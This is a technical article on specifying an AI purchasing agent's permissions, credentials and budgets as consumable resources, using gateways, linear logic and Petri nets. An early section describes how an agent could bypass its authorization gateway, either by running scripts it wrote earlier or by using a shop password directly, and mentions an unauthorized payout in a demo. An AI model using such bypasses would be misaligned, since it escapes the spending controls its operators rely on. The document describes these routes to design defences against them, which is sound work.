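# Specifying AI agent permissions, credentials and budgets as consumable resources

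## Permissions that run out and permissions that do not

In computer security, an authorization states which actions a person or program may take on which objects. Many authorizations are reusable, meaning that using them leaves them unchanged. Read access to a product catalogue, for example, is the same after a thousand searches. Other authorizations are consumable, meaning that each use reduces or ends them. Permission to spend $500 shrinks with every purchase, and a manager's approval for a single order ends once the order is placed. *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* (Bowers, Bauer and colleagues, 2007) describes consumable authority as authority that its holder can exercise only a limited number of times, and gives spending money and selling theatre tickets as examples. An AI agent that buys things for a company needs both kinds of authority, and whoever writes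 its permissions has to distinguish them.

### Agents, credentials and the gateway

NIST, the US standards institute, defines AI agents as software systems that use data and algorithms to perform tasks autonomously. In the agents discussed here, a language model picks the next step and the software around it carries that step out. The model requests the step by writing a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments in a fixed format. For example, a tool call might search the catalogue for desk lamps or order item 4471 for $300. Some tool calls only fetch information, while others have an effect, meaning a change in the world such as a payment, a sent message or a deletion. A call to a shop or paid service usually needs a credential, which is data that shows the caller is allowed to use the service. A common credential is an API key, a secret string that a service issues to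 its customer.

A tool call requests an action but does not authorize it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) argues that once a model has read untrusted content, its tool calls cannot count as authorization decisions. The paper audits the default paths in the agent-building toolkits LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe Agent Toolkit, and concludes that they leave authorization to the application developer. In its demonstration, an unguarded framework made an unauthorized payout in a mock payment system, but the same call failed when a check was placed in front of the tool.

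The gateway is the trusted program that makes such a check before every call. The security literature also calls it a reference monitor. It compares the proposed call with the grants in the ledger, which is its durable record of grants, reservations and spending. Each grant gives authority for an action on an object, up to a remaining quantity. The gateway has to check the call's arguments as well as the tool. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that run on computer clusters, gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a service should run. Setting the number to three is harmless, but setting it to zero causes an outage. A list of allowed tool names cannot distinguish those calls. The price in a purchasing agent's call matters in the same way.

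None of this helps if a payment can bypass the check. Every access must go through it, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation, after a design principle of the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a scheme of signed permits for agent actions, includes a test that deliberately opens a direct path to the protected operation. The operation then takes place even though every permit check on the normal path still works. Completeness is also easy to overestimate. *Governed MCP* (2026), a design that puts the gateway in the operating system's kernel, withdraws an earlier claim of "123 paths, 100% mediated" after a recount on the running system found 59 reachable paths, 43 of them mediated.

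A specification writer should consider two ways an agent can bypass the gateway. The first is indirect action. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gateway that inspects tool calls will miss a command inside a script that the agent wrote earlier and now runs. The system it describes therefore enforces rules in the operating system, where the script's actions are also visible. The second is direct use of a credential. *Back to the Future* (2026), a NIST blog post on agent identity, says that people commonly share their own credentials with agents, and that anyone who gets hold of an API key can call the service with it. If the purchasing agent knows the password for the supplier's shop and can open a web page, it can order without the gateway, and the ledger will still show $500 after the shop charges the company's card. The gateway should therefore hold the payment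 credential.

### Why lists and ordinary logic do not count

The classic forms of permission do not include a quantity. The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines an access control list as a list of the principals (people or programs) that may have access to some object, and a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's right to the object it names. Suppose the list for the company's shop account has the entry "purchasing agent: orders up to $500". The gateway approves one order for $300 and then another, because it compares each order with the entry and the entry has not changed. After ten such orders, the agent has spent $3,000 without breaking a rule. The $500 is a ceiling, an upper limit with no record of past spending. The company wanted a running balance, the amount still unspent, which falls with every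 use.

Ordinary logic also lets a premise be used any number of times. In logic-based access control, each credential is a digitally signed statement, and a program requesting access presents a proof with those statements as premises. Suppose the premises are that the manager approves an order, and that if the manager approves an order, the agent may place one. It follows that the agent may place an order. The first premise is still true after the inference, so the agent can draw the same conclusion tomorrow. This is right for facts, since proving a theorem doesn't use up its axioms, but wrong for an approval meant to cover one order.

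Copying makes the problem worse. Bowers and colleagues observe that a signed credential is easy to copy and, once its signature has been checked, can serve as a premise in any number of proofs, so a client could pay for several computing jobs with the same funds. Checking the signature confirms who issued the credential but not whether it has already been used. Copying a reusable credential affects only who can act. A second holder of the catalogue credential can also search, but the number of permitted searches was already unlimited. But copying the approval turns one permitted order into two, unless a shared record shows that the first copy has been used.

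When statements are read as resources, "approval" stands for one approval that somebody has, and a rule describes an exchange, such as one approval and $300 for one order. The exchange uses up both the approval and the money, so the same approval cannot produce a second order. A linear resource must be used exactly once, while an affine resource can be used once or not at all. Most permissions to spend are affine, since a buyer who finds the right lamp without using a permitted price look-up has done nothing wrong. A duty, such as settling or releasing money that the gateway has set aside for a pending order, is closer to linear.

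Ordinary logic can describe a budget if every statement carries a time or step number ("after step 7 the balance is $200") and the writer specifies what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Designers have also handled such changes outside the logic. According to Bowers and colleagues, earlier systems typically handled revocation and expiry this way. Linear logic and Petri nets build subtraction into their rules. In linear logic, an inference uses up its premises, and in a Petri net, marks move from place to place in a diagram.

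### A purchasing agent and its inventory

For example, a company might set up an agent to buy equipment. The agent has a $500 budget, in five units of $100, and one approval, which is good for one order. An order costs $300. The agent may also make three price look-ups, which the company has prepaid, so they don't reduce the $500. It has a reusable credential for searching the supplier's catalogue, and it may pass $200 of its budget to a helper agent for side costs such as delivery.

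The agent can pass $200 to the helper and then spend its remaining $300 on the order, or it can order first and then pass on the remaining $200. Either way, the agent ends with no money, the helper has $200, the supplier has $300, and the approval has been used. The agent cannot place a second order because it has neither an approval nor money. The helper cannot order either, because it has no approval and is $100 short.

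Before anyone writes rules for this agent, it pays to draw up an inventory.

| Grant | Kind | Unit and quantity | Issuer | What counts as one use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Divisible | $100; five units | Finance office | A payment, which takes as many units as the price requires |
| Order approval | Counted | One order; one unit | Manager | One order that the gateway lets through |
| Price look-ups | Counted | One request; three units | Purchasing office | One request that the gateway lets through, answered or not |
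| Catalogue search | Reusable | None | Supplier | Any search; nothing is deducted |

A counted grant goes down by one at each use. A divisible grant goes down by an amount that depends on the call, and its holder can split it between agents who then spend their parts separately. The permission to pass on $200 is a condition on the budget that at most two of its five $100 units may go to the helper. The transfer spends nothing, since the units only move to a new holder. A ledger that counts in units of $100 cannot record a price of $250, so a real one would count cents.

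Any permission in the inventory could have an expiry date, whether or not use consumes it. A catalogue credential that expires at midnight allows any number of searches until then, whereas an approval valid until Friday ends when the agent places an order or when the approval expires. The example starts with no expiry dates, so at first only use reduces what the agent holds.

Specifications are most often vague in the last column, and Bowers and colleagues explain why the moment of use is hard to define. If a credential counts as used when the monitor checks the proof, the proof's validity depends on when it is checked, so nobody can judge it from the proof alone. If a credential counts as used whenever the search for a proof touches it, the many searches that fail will use up credentials. They instead count it as used after the search succeeds but before the check begins, when a service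 named in the credential confirms that the credential is still available and records the use.

An agent raises the same difficulty, because a model may draft several plans and carry out only one, and drafting should not use up permissions. In *Agenra*, a policy language for agent permissions (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), the monitor deducts quota and approval after a call has passed every check and before the tool runs, so a call that then fails still uses its quota. The inventory deducts at the same point. Whether to restore the $300 after a failed order is a separate decision.

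### What developers write today

Evidence on the rules people give their agents comes mostly from instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which developers tell coding agents how to work on a project. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected these files from public GitHub repositories for *FAVA*, a system that turns written tasks into checkable permissions. They included only AI-agent projects created or actively maintained in 2026, and removed repositories that were inactive, contained no code, had inflated popularity ratings or were stubs. Among the statements governing what an agent may execute, they found rules that depend on sequence in 90% of the repositories, such as a ban on committing code before running the tests. Over 40% had nested or conditional rules, such as allowing internet access only for queries to an official interface.

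These figures need care because Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of repositories and have no category for budgets or limits on use. A rule about sequence depends on history but does not necessarily consume anything. For example, their formula for the testing rule permits a commit if the record of earlier events contains a passed test. Events are never removed from that record, so a single pass permits any number of later commits. The rule's English wording could also mean that each commit needs a fresh pass, which would make the permission consumable.

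Zheng and colleagues give a better-documented count from a similar sample. On 23 May 2026, their 64 repositories contained 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 require, forbid or condition some action. Only 16% of those rules depend on earlier events, though 81% of the repositories have at least one that does. A high share of repositories can therefore have such rules even when most rules depend only on the present action or text. But the 16% may be too low for our purpose, because Zheng and colleagues class "Do not update dependencies without approval" as a rule that can be checked from a single event. That is correct if an approval lasts, but if it covers only one update, the gateway also has to track whether an earlier update has used it.

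Such rules look less common outside AI-agent projects. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, surveyed 22,854 popular repositories and found instruction files in 26.3% of them. He estimates that 54.7% of the instruction sets tie a rule to a moment in the workflow and 53.7% state an exception. His categories differ from those in *FAVA*, so the comparison with 90% is only rough. Language models did the labelling in his survey and much of it for Zheng and colleagues, and Zarzycki found that the models' labels matched one another far more closely than they matched a human reader's.

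Writing a rule down does not enforce it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 CLAUDE.md files and estimated that only about 4–16% of the security rules its method retrieved had a matching built-in control in Claude Code, the coding agent that reads those files. The rest depend on how the model reads them or on extra code. A line such as "spend no more than $500" in an instruction file would also depend on the model's reading unless a gateway tracks the balance.

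For a gateway to enforce a specification, the specification must state three things about every row of the inventory. The first is how the authority is granted, including who may create it, in what quantity, and how much of it the holder may pass on. The second is how it is used up, including which call spends which grant, when, and what happens to the quantity if the call fails. The third is how it is withdrawn, for example when the manager changes her mind after $200 has gone to the helper and a $300 order is already on its way to the supplier.

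## Writing grants and uses in linear logic

In linear logic, which the logician Jean-Yves Girard published in 1987, a proof uses up its assumptions. The assumptions can therefore list an agent's grants, and a proof can show what the agent can obtain by using them. Researchers have already applied linear logic to software agents. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, 2003) compares six languages for specifying agents and building prototypes of them, one of which is based on linear logic.

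### Two lists of assumptions

The basic statement of linear logic is called a judgment:

```
Γ; Δ ⊢ F
```

Γ and Δ (gamma and delta) are lists of assumptions, F is the desired result, and the sign ⊢ reads "proves". Bowers and colleagues explain that the judgment means one can obtain one copy of F by using each formula in Δ exactly once and the formulas in Γ any number of times. Reusable grants therefore belong in Γ and consumable grants in Δ. The order of formulas in either list doesn't matter, but the number of copies in Δ does, because two copies of an approval provide two uses.

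In ordinary logic, the contraction rule lets a proof use an assumption more than once, and the weakening rule lets it include assumptions it never uses. *Logic and linear algebra* (2014) describes contraction as the claim that a resource is potentially infinite, which is often but not always sensible. Linear logic keeps both rules for Γ and drops both for Δ. An approval in Δ therefore cannot authorize two orders, because there is no contraction, and the proof must use it, because there is no weakening.

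The rule *hyp* proves F when Δ contains F and nothing else. The rule *copy* adds a copy of a formula from Γ to Δ and leaves the original in Γ.

Four connectives are enough for most grants.

| Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A ⊗ B | Both A and B, each with its own resources | An approval and $100 |
| A ⊸ B | Uses up A and yields B | A paid look-up becomes a price |
| A & B | A or B, as the holder chooses, but not both | A lamp or a chair |
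| !A | A, any number of times | Catalogue search |

A proof of A ⊗ B has to divide Δ into two non-overlapping parts and prove A from one and B from the other, which rules out double spending. *A Logic for Policy Based Resource Exchanges in Multiagent Systems* (Ceragioli, Degano and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Bob hands Alice one kiwi. Alice gives him a lemon in return, and her partner Carl also gives him a lemon because Alice received a kiwi. Each lemon transfer satisfies the giver's own policy, so two separate checks would pass. But a proof of both exchanges together needs two kiwis, and Bob handed over only one.

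The connective & lets the agent choose one of two results. If the manager approves either a lamp or a chair, the order rule should end in "lamp & chair". With ⊗ instead, the agent would get both for the same $300. The connective ⊕ also gives one of two results, but the agent doesn't choose which, so it suits cases such as a supplier's decision to accept or refuse an order.

Under the rule for !, a proof of !A may not use any of the consumable grants in Δ, so an agent that holds a single-use approval cannot derive a reusable one from it.

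### Placing one order

The purchasing agent's grants in this notation are below. A superscript is the number of copies, so unit³ means unit ⊗ unit ⊗ unit, and each unit represents $100.

```
Γ:  search
    approval ⊗ unit³ ⊸ order
    lookup ⊸ !price

Δ:  approval
    unit, unit, unit, unit, unit
    lookup, lookup, lookup
```

The order rule is in Γ because it is company policy and holds for every order. The formulas on the rule's left-hand side limit the agent. The look-up rule yields !price because the agent can consult a price any number of times once it has paid for the answer.

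Suppose the agent wants to place one order and keep everything else. It needs a proof of this judgment:

```
Γ; approval, unit⁵, lookup³ ⊢ order ⊗ unit² ⊗ lookup³
```

It is easiest to work backwards from the goal.

1. Copy the order rule from Γ into Δ.
2. Apply the rule for ⊸, which divides Δ into a payment and a remainder. The approval and three units form the payment. Two units and three look-ups remain, and the new order joins them.
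3. Show that the payment is sufficient, which means proving approval ⊗ unit³ from the approval and three units. Dividing these four formulas leaves four small judgments, such as approval ⊢ approval, and *hyp* proves each one.
4. Show that the remainder gives the goal. It consists of one order, two units and three look-ups, and *hyp* again proves each of the six.

Every formula in Δ went into exactly one use of *hyp*. The agent now has an order, $200 and three look-ups.

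A second order has no proof. Only the order rule yields an order, and it requires an approval. No approval is left and no rule in Γ creates one, so step 3 fails however the proof divides Δ. There is also too little money, since two units remain and the rule takes three. Contraction would permit the second order by duplicating the approval and one of the original five units, which gives the two approvals and six units that two orders require. The agent would then have spent $600 from a budget of $500. For rules this simple, a program can decide whether a proof exists, and Ceragioli and colleagues do so by translating the question into Petri nets.

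To model passing money to the helper, the formulas must record who holds each resource. Ceragioli and colleagues write r@a for a resource r that agent a holds, and they treat r@a ⊸ r@b as a transfer that can run only once. The company can therefore add two copies of unit@agent ⊸ unit@helper to Δ as consumable grants and write the order rule for resources held by the agent. Each copy allows one transfer of $100, and a third transfer has no proof. If the company put the same formula in Γ, the agent could pass on all five units.

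### Leftover grants

The goal above lists the leftover resources. A goal of only "order" would have no proof, because two units and three look-ups would remain and strict linear logic has no rule for discarding them.

Affine logic restores weakening for Δ and still excludes contraction, so a proof may ignore any grant but can't use one twice. Bowers and colleagues say that either logic would prevent overspending. They chose linear logic so that consumable credentials could not silently disappear in the middle of a proof.

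Linear logic can also admit leftovers through the formula ⊤ ("top"), which any list of resources proves. The goal order ⊗ ⊤ requires an order and allows anything else to be left over. This lets the writer choose which goals allow leftovers and keep the others strict. *Proof Theory for Authorization Logic* (Garg, 2009) nevertheless excludes ⊤, because its monitor counts how often each consumable credential appears among a proof's linear assumptions and deducts that many uses. A proof that ended in ⊤ could list three look-ups it did not need, and the monitor would deduct all three.

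The choice between affine and strict linear logic depends on what Δ lists. If Δ holds everything the agent has for the whole task, some resources will normally be left over, and affine logic describes this well. If Δ holds only the grants submitted with one call, strict linear logic is better. For example, the agent submits an approval and three units, and the call uses all four. The other $200 stays in the ledger and never enters the proof. Strict linear logic also protects money that the gateway has set aside for a pending order. In affine logic, a proof may drop a $300 reservation, so the money is lost without being spent.

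A limit such as "at most three look-ups" has its own notation in bounded linear logic, which Girard, Andre Scedrov and Philip Scott introduced in 1992. *Formalization and Implementation of Safe Destination Passing in Pure Functional Programming Settings* (2026) explains that it attaches a number to !, so that a writer can restrict the uses of an assumption to any value instead of only one or unlimited. The look-ups become !₃lookup. Plain linear logic can express the same limit with three copies of lookup & 1, where 1 stands for no resource at all. The holder of each copy may take a look-up or take nothing. (Garg calls his own logic BLL, for a linear extension of his earlier logic BL. It is not bounded linear logic, which has the same abbreviation.)

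Copies become impractical for money counted in cents, since $500 would need 50,000 of them. Garg writes the amount into the formula instead. In his example, a person who has $N, with N at least 10, gets a cinema ticket and keeps $(N − 10). The order rule in that style is:

```
approval ⊗ budget(N) ⊗ (N ≥ 300) ⊸ order ⊗ budget(N − 300)
```

This handles any amount, but it is slightly inconvenient because, as Garg notes, a rule that only reads the balance has to use it up and put it back.

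### Who issued the grant

So far an approval is just present in Δ, and nothing shows that it came from the manager. Authorization logics add the form "A says F" to show who made a statement. *Belief Semantics of Authorization Logic* (2013) illustrates this with a printer whose guard requires a proof that the print server says the job may print. A user's own statement is enough only if the print server has declared that the user speaks for it.

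Garg, Bauer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Logic of Authorization and Knowledge*, combine this form with linear logic. They compare a single-use statement to a personal cheque for $10, which commits the signer to pay but which the recipient can cash only once. Two rules govern what people say. Everyone is taken to affirm whatever is true. In the other direction, a proof may treat "the manager says F" as F only while it is establishing something else that the manager says. The manager's statements therefore carry no weight in the finance office's name. The order rule can state whose word it needs:

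```
(manager says approval) ⊗ (finance says unit)³ ⊸ order
```

The rule doesn't apply if the agent itself says "approval", and the manager saying there is another $1,000 in the budget doesn't make it apply either.

Garg and colleagues also write possession as "K has A". A proof that K can obtain something may use only what K has. The helper therefore cannot place an order with the agent's approval, even though both are working on the same task.

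Delegation is an implication between two people's statements. Bowers and colleagues use delegate(A, B, U) to mean that whenever B says someone may perform action U, A says so too. If the delegation is in Δ, it works once. In their example, Alice is out of town and her student Bob needs a book from her office, so she signs a delegation that lets him open the door once. The definition covers every set of parameters for the action, so a one-time delegation of "pay" allows only one payment but does not limit the amount.

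### What cut elimination secures

The argument against a second order assumed that one can check every possible proof. But proofs can also use lemmas, and there are infinitely many to try. The rule for using lemmas is called cut. If Δ₁ proves A, and Δ₂ together with A proves F, then Δ₁ and Δ₂ together prove F. A proof that uses the lemma A therefore also consumes Δ₁, the resources used to prove A. Garg and colleagues prove cut elimination for their logic: anything provable with lemmas is also provable without them. So if no direct proof yields an order, no proof that uses lemmas yields one either.

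The fruit-trading logic lacks this property, so new exchanges become provable when Ceragioli and colleagues add cut to it. For example, Alice can promise Bob a lemon she doesn't have, then repay the debt by using one of the mandarins he gives her to buy a lemon from Carl. They add the rule deliberately, but in a purchasing system it could let an agent spend a refund before it arrives.

Garg and colleagues use cut elimination, together with a related result about the order of proof steps, to show that a policy keeps certain sums constant. In their course-registration example, a rule takes the number of free seats and the student's remaining credits, and returns lower values for both along with a registration. They prove that the number of free seats plus registered students stays constant for each course. Similarly, in the purchasing agent's policy, the number of approvals plus orders is always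 one, and the agent's units, the helper's units and three units for each order always add up to five.

These proofs require every rule to apply in one step. Suppose a student has enough credits and the course has a seat, but she has no free time slot. A system that collected the conditions one at a time could take the seat count and her credits before finding that the rule can't be completed. Nobody else could then join the course, and she would have no credits left for another. Garg and colleagues therefore turn each policy rule into a single inference that needs all its conditions at once. A gateway likewise has to take the approval and the $300 in one step.

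A constant total doesn't guarantee that there is enough money to cover every promised payment. In their bank example, the total in all accounts never changes, and neither does anyone's net worth. Yet anyone may sign a cheque for any amount, and the bank cashes it only if the balance covers it. Somebody with $500 can sign two $300 cheques, but only one will clear. If the agent can commit the company to a purchase before paying, the gateway has to set the money aside when the agent commits.

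### How a record enforces the proof

A proof checker can detect when one proof uses the same approval twice, but not when two proofs, sent to two different machines, each use it once. Bowers and colleagues worked on this problem for Grey, a system at Carnegie Mellon University that lets people open office doors with their smartphones.

Bowers and colleagues deduct a use between the search for a proof and the final check, in a step they call ratification. Deducting it during the search would waste credentials on failed attempts, and deducting it at the final check would make a proof's validity depend on the time. Each consumable credential names a ratifier, an online server that counts its uses. After Alice finishes a proof, she sends it to the ratifier of every consumable credential in it. Each ratifier examines the proof, checks that the credential has uses left, records the new use and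 signs a confirmation. The reference monitor puts a consumable credential in Δ only if a matching confirmation comes with it.

The confirmation is valid for only one proof. The ratifier signs the credential together with the whole proof and its goal. The goal contains a nonce, a new number that the monitor generates for each request. Without this link, Alice could copy the credential and its confirmation and use them again.

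Two conditions define correct ratification:

- **Bounded Use:** across all the proofs in the system, a credential appears in the linear assumptions no more often than its permitted number of uses.
- **Atomicity:** either every ratifier involved records the uses in a proof, and the proof then passes the check, or none of them records anything.

In Bowers and colleagues' example of an Atomicity failure, the ratifier for Alice's money records her payment to a cinema that turns out to have no seats left. To prevent this, the ratifiers run a contract-signing protocol, in which either all honest parties get the fully signed contract or nobody does. Such protocols often rely on a trusted third party to settle disputes. Bowers and colleagues warn against giving that role to the requester, since a dishonest requester could gain unlimited use of a credential.

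Their payment example combines all the parts. Alice wants to buy $100 of goods from Bob. He asks her to prove that the Automated Clearing House, which handles transfers between banks, says he will receive $100 in this transaction. The example involves seven credentials.

| Credential | Signer | Content | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Alice | Pay Bob $100 in this transaction | Γ |
| C1 | Alice's bank | Alice speaks for the account holder of that name | Γ |
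| C2 | Bank certifier | The bank speaks for the "BankA" on the certifier's list | Γ |
| C3 | Clearing house | The certifier may authorize payments for the clearing house | Γ |
| C4 | Bank certifier | The listed bank may authorize payments for the certifier | Γ |
| C5 | Alice's bank | The account holder may authorize payments for the bank | Δ |
| C6 | The bank's ratifier | C5 is good for this proof of this payment | Added last |

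The proof starts from Alice's order to pay (C0) and turns it into a statement by the account holder (using C1), then by the bank (C5), the certifier's listed bank (C2), the certifier (C4) and finally the clearing house (C3). Only C5 is consumable. Alice sends the finished proof to the bank's ratifier, which deducts $100 from her account, transfers it to the clearing house and signs C6. Bob checks everything and hands over the goods. When he later cashes the proof, the bank records the nonce so that he cannot cash the proof again.

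C5 doesn't mention an amount or a balance. The proof shows that the payment uses the delegation once, but the ratifier subtracts the amount from the balance. The encoding with five budget units puts more of the arithmetic into the logic, but some program still has to keep track of how many units are left.

Bowers and colleagues measured the overhead of ratification with two to five ratifiers, each running on its own 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 computer. With n ratifiers, their protocol takes O(n³) messages in O(n²) rounds, and each message carries a cryptographic proof about its contents. With cubic growth, five ratifiers need about 16 times as many messages as two. Checking the logic took little time by comparison. A ratifier needed about 50 milliseconds to verify a proof with five reusable and five consumable credentials, and another 45 to verify the digital certificates. These times come from an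 early prototype written mostly in Java, so they are a poor guide to present speeds, but the growth in messages is a property of the protocol and would remain on faster machines. Bowers and colleagues expect a typical proof to need at most two consumable credentials, and their door and payment examples need one each.

The purchasing agent can avoid the protocol if one ledger holds both the approval and the budget, because the gateway can then deduct them in a single database transaction. The company needs something like contract signing only if the manager and the finance office keep separate records.

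Garg considers such a central record for a file system that verifies proofs ahead of time and then issues a pass for later access. He has the file system count uses when somebody presents the pass. If it counted them at verification, the holder could present the pass repeatedly, or use up the credential without ever presenting the pass. Issuers report their consumable credentials to the file system's database, and the file system can reject unreported ones.

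Bowers and colleagues considered moving enforcement into the logic but decided against it. They wanted a policy to be able to state that a credential is good for one use without describing the servers that keep count, so that different mechanisms could enforce the same policy. They still wanted linear logic for the proofs because it prevents a $10 credential from being counted twice within a single proof. An online record enforces the consumption that the logic specifies.

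Recent designs for AI agents separate the two in much the same way. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026), the system consumes a permit by adding its identifier to a record of used permits, in the same indivisible step as the effect, rather than by deleting the permit. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) makes the general point that a logic for reasoning about limited resources does not by itself supply the messages and durable records that keep two helpers from both owning the last unit.

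The record also determines what enters Δ. Linear logic guarantees that one approval yields at most one order, but it cannot check that the manager approved only once. Suppose the agent's request for approval times out and the agent asks again. If the gateway records a new approval each time it receives the manager's answer, one decision can produce two orders, each with a valid proof. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) addresses this by giving every confirmation a fixed identity that retries must reuse. A repeated request for the same action then returns the existing record, with any uses it has left.

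## Writing the same rules as a Petri net

A Petri net is a diagram of resources and the actions that use them. It can express the same rules as the linear logic formulas and makes limits easier to check, because simple addition shows what is left after any series of actions. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses such a net to decide whether an AI agent's tool call may run.

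### Places, marks and firing

A net has places, drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as bars or squares. Each place holds zero or more marks (most authors call them tokens). Each transition stands for an action that removes marks from some places and adds marks to others. Arrows called arcs connect places and transitions, and the weight of an arc is the number of marks that move along it. A transition is enabled when every place with an arc to that transition holds at least as many marks as the arc's weight. An enabled transition may fire, which removes and adds all the marks in a single step. The marking is the number of marks in each place at a given moment.

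The purchasing agent's net has nine places and four transitions. At the start, "budget" holds five marks of $100 each, "approval" holds one, "look-ups" holds three, and "search" holds one for the catalogue credential. "Transfer permits" holds two, because at most $200 may go to the helper. The places "orders", "spent", "prices" and "helper" start empty.

| Transition | Marks it takes | Marks it adds |
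|---|---|---|
| Order | 1 approval, 3 budget | 1 orders, 3 spent |
| Look up | 1 look-ups | 1 prices |
| Search | 1 search | 1 search |
| Transfer | 1 budget, 1 transfer permits | 1 helper |

When the order transition fires, it removes the approval mark and three of the five budget marks, and adds one mark to "orders" and three to "spent". A second order is not enabled, because "approval" is empty and "budget" has one mark too few. The agent can still transfer the last $200 or leave it unspent, since an enabled transition doesn't have to fire. Nets therefore allow leftovers, as affine logic does, but a mark stays where it is until a transition removes it.

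The search transition puts back the mark it takes, so the agent can search any number of times. Gu and Zhu call a condition "spent" if firing uses up the mark and "tested" if firing returns it. Adding an arc from the order transition back to "approval" would change that condition from spent to tested, and one approval would then allow any number of orders, as long as there was money. Anyone reviewing a net should check every consumable grant for such a return arc.

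### The incidence matrix

Two tables of numbers describe all the arcs. *Pre* lists the marks that each transition takes from each place, and *Post* lists the marks that it adds. The incidence matrix is the difference, C = Post − Pre, and gives the net change. For the purchasing agent it looks like this, with the starting marks in the second column:

| Place | Start | Order | Look up | Search | Transfer |
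|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| budget | 5 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| spent | 0 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| helper | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| transfer permits | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| approval | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| orders | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| look-ups | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| prices | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| search | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The matrix gives the marking after any run:

```
M = M₀ + C·y
```

M₀ is the starting marking, and y lists how many times each transition has fired. After one order and two transfers, the budget row gives 5 − 3 − 2 = 0, "helper" holds two marks and "spent" holds three. The equation, called the state equation, gives the same result whether the order or the transfers came first.

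The subtraction loses the fact that a search needs the credential, because the search column contains only zeros. A gateway therefore still has to check *Pre* before it lets a transition fire. For the same reason, the equation can allow markings that no run reaches. Suppose a transition needs $100 in the budget, returns it and adds a quote. If the budget starts empty, the equation still permits a marking with a quote, although the transition can never fire. The equation can therefore prove that a marking is unreachable, but not that it is reachable.

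### Place invariants

A place invariant is a weighted sum of marks that no transition can change, so it keeps its starting value in every run. A weighted sum is invariant if, in each column of the matrix C, the entries multiplied by the weights of their places add up to zero. In matrix notation the condition is xᵀC = 0, where x lists the weights.

Leave out transfers for a moment and add "budget" to "spent". The order column gives −3 + 3 = 0, and the look-up and search columns have zeros in both rows. The sum starts at 5 + 0, so:

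```
budget + spent = 5
```

A place cannot hold fewer than zero marks, so "spent" can never exceed five. The agent cannot spend more than $500, however many calls it makes and in whatever order. Adding "approval" to "orders" works the same way. The order column gives −1 + 1 = 0, the other columns have zeros, and the sum starts at one:

```
approval + orders = 1
```

So no run contains two orders, and once there is an order, the approval is gone.

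The transfer transition breaks the first of these invariants, because its column has −1 for "budget" and 0 for "spent". The money has moved to the helper, and including the helper's place restores the sum. The full net has these invariants, among others:

| Invariant | What it proves for every run |
|---|---|
| budget + helper + spent = 5 | The agent and the helper together never have or spend more than $500 |
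| approval + orders = 1 | There is at most one order |
| spent − 3 × orders = 0 | The agent pays $300 for each order and nothing otherwise |
| transfer permits + helper = 2 | The helper never receives more than $200 |
| look-ups + prices = 3 | The agent makes at most three paid look-ups |

Together, the second and third invariants show that the supplier never receives more than $300. If the company later gives the helper a transition for paying delivery charges, which moves marks from "helper" to "spent", the first invariant still holds but the third and fourth fail. The company has to check the column of every new transition in this way.

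Garg and colleagues needed cut elimination to show that such sums stay constant in linear logic, but in a net it takes only one addition per column, without listing the possible markings. The example has only 24 markings (an order or none, zero to two transfers, and zero to three look-ups), but the same additions would work for a budget counted in cents.

Invariants do not guarantee that anything useful will happen, since an agent that never acts satisfies all five. They may also permit a harmful marking. Gu and Zhu's main example is a net with 20 places and 18 transitions for an agent that releases software. One invariant keeps a single mark among seven places: the available reviewer, the approval, the four stages and outcomes of a normal release, and a place for releases published while an incident has frozen all releases. This ensures that one reviewer's approval leads to at most one release,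 but the mark can still reach the last place. Preventing that requires an additional monitor that refuses some enabled transitions.

Gu and Zhu also point out that a Petri net needs only one place to express the rule that actions never outnumber approvals. That place holds the unspent approvals, however many there are. A finite automaton, a simpler model with a fixed list of states, would need a separate state for every possible number of unspent approvals, so its designer has to set a maximum in advance.

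### How nets correspond to linear logic

Translating a net into linear logic is mechanical. Each place becomes an atom, which is a formula with no parts. A marking becomes a list of atoms joined by ⊗, with one copy per mark. Each transition becomes a ⊸ rule in Γ, because firing a transition does not use up the transition itself. The order transition becomes:

```
approval ⊗ unit³ ⊸ order ⊗ spent³
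```

This is the earlier order rule with the spent money added so that it can be counted.

In this fragment of the logic, a net can get from one marking to another exactly when the second can be proved from the first and the rules in Γ. The proof for a single firing splits the marking into the marks that the transition takes and the rest. It applies the ⊸ rule to the marks taken and uses ⊗ to carry the rest along unchanged. When two transitions fire in succession, the cut rule joins their proofs, with the marking between them as the lemma.

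Several researchers noticed the link between Petri nets and linear logic soon after Girard introduced the logic. *Nets as Tensor Theories* (Gunter and Gehlot, 1989) represents a net as a theory and a computation on it as a proof. *Linear Logic on Petri Nets* (Engberg and Winskel, 1994) credits the link to Gunter and Gehlot and, independently, to Andrea Asperti and Carolyn Brown. *The ILLTP Library for Intuitionistic Linear Logic* (Olarte, Pimentel and colleagues, 2019) puts the translation to practical use, applying it to a public collection of Petri nets to obtain 3,137 test problems for linear logic provers.

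⊤ accepts any leftovers, so a goal that ends in it can hide unwanted marks. For this reason, Engberg and Winskel prefer to name the whole marking when they ask whether one of two processes can take a shared resource in *Completeness Results for Linear Logic on Petri Nets*.

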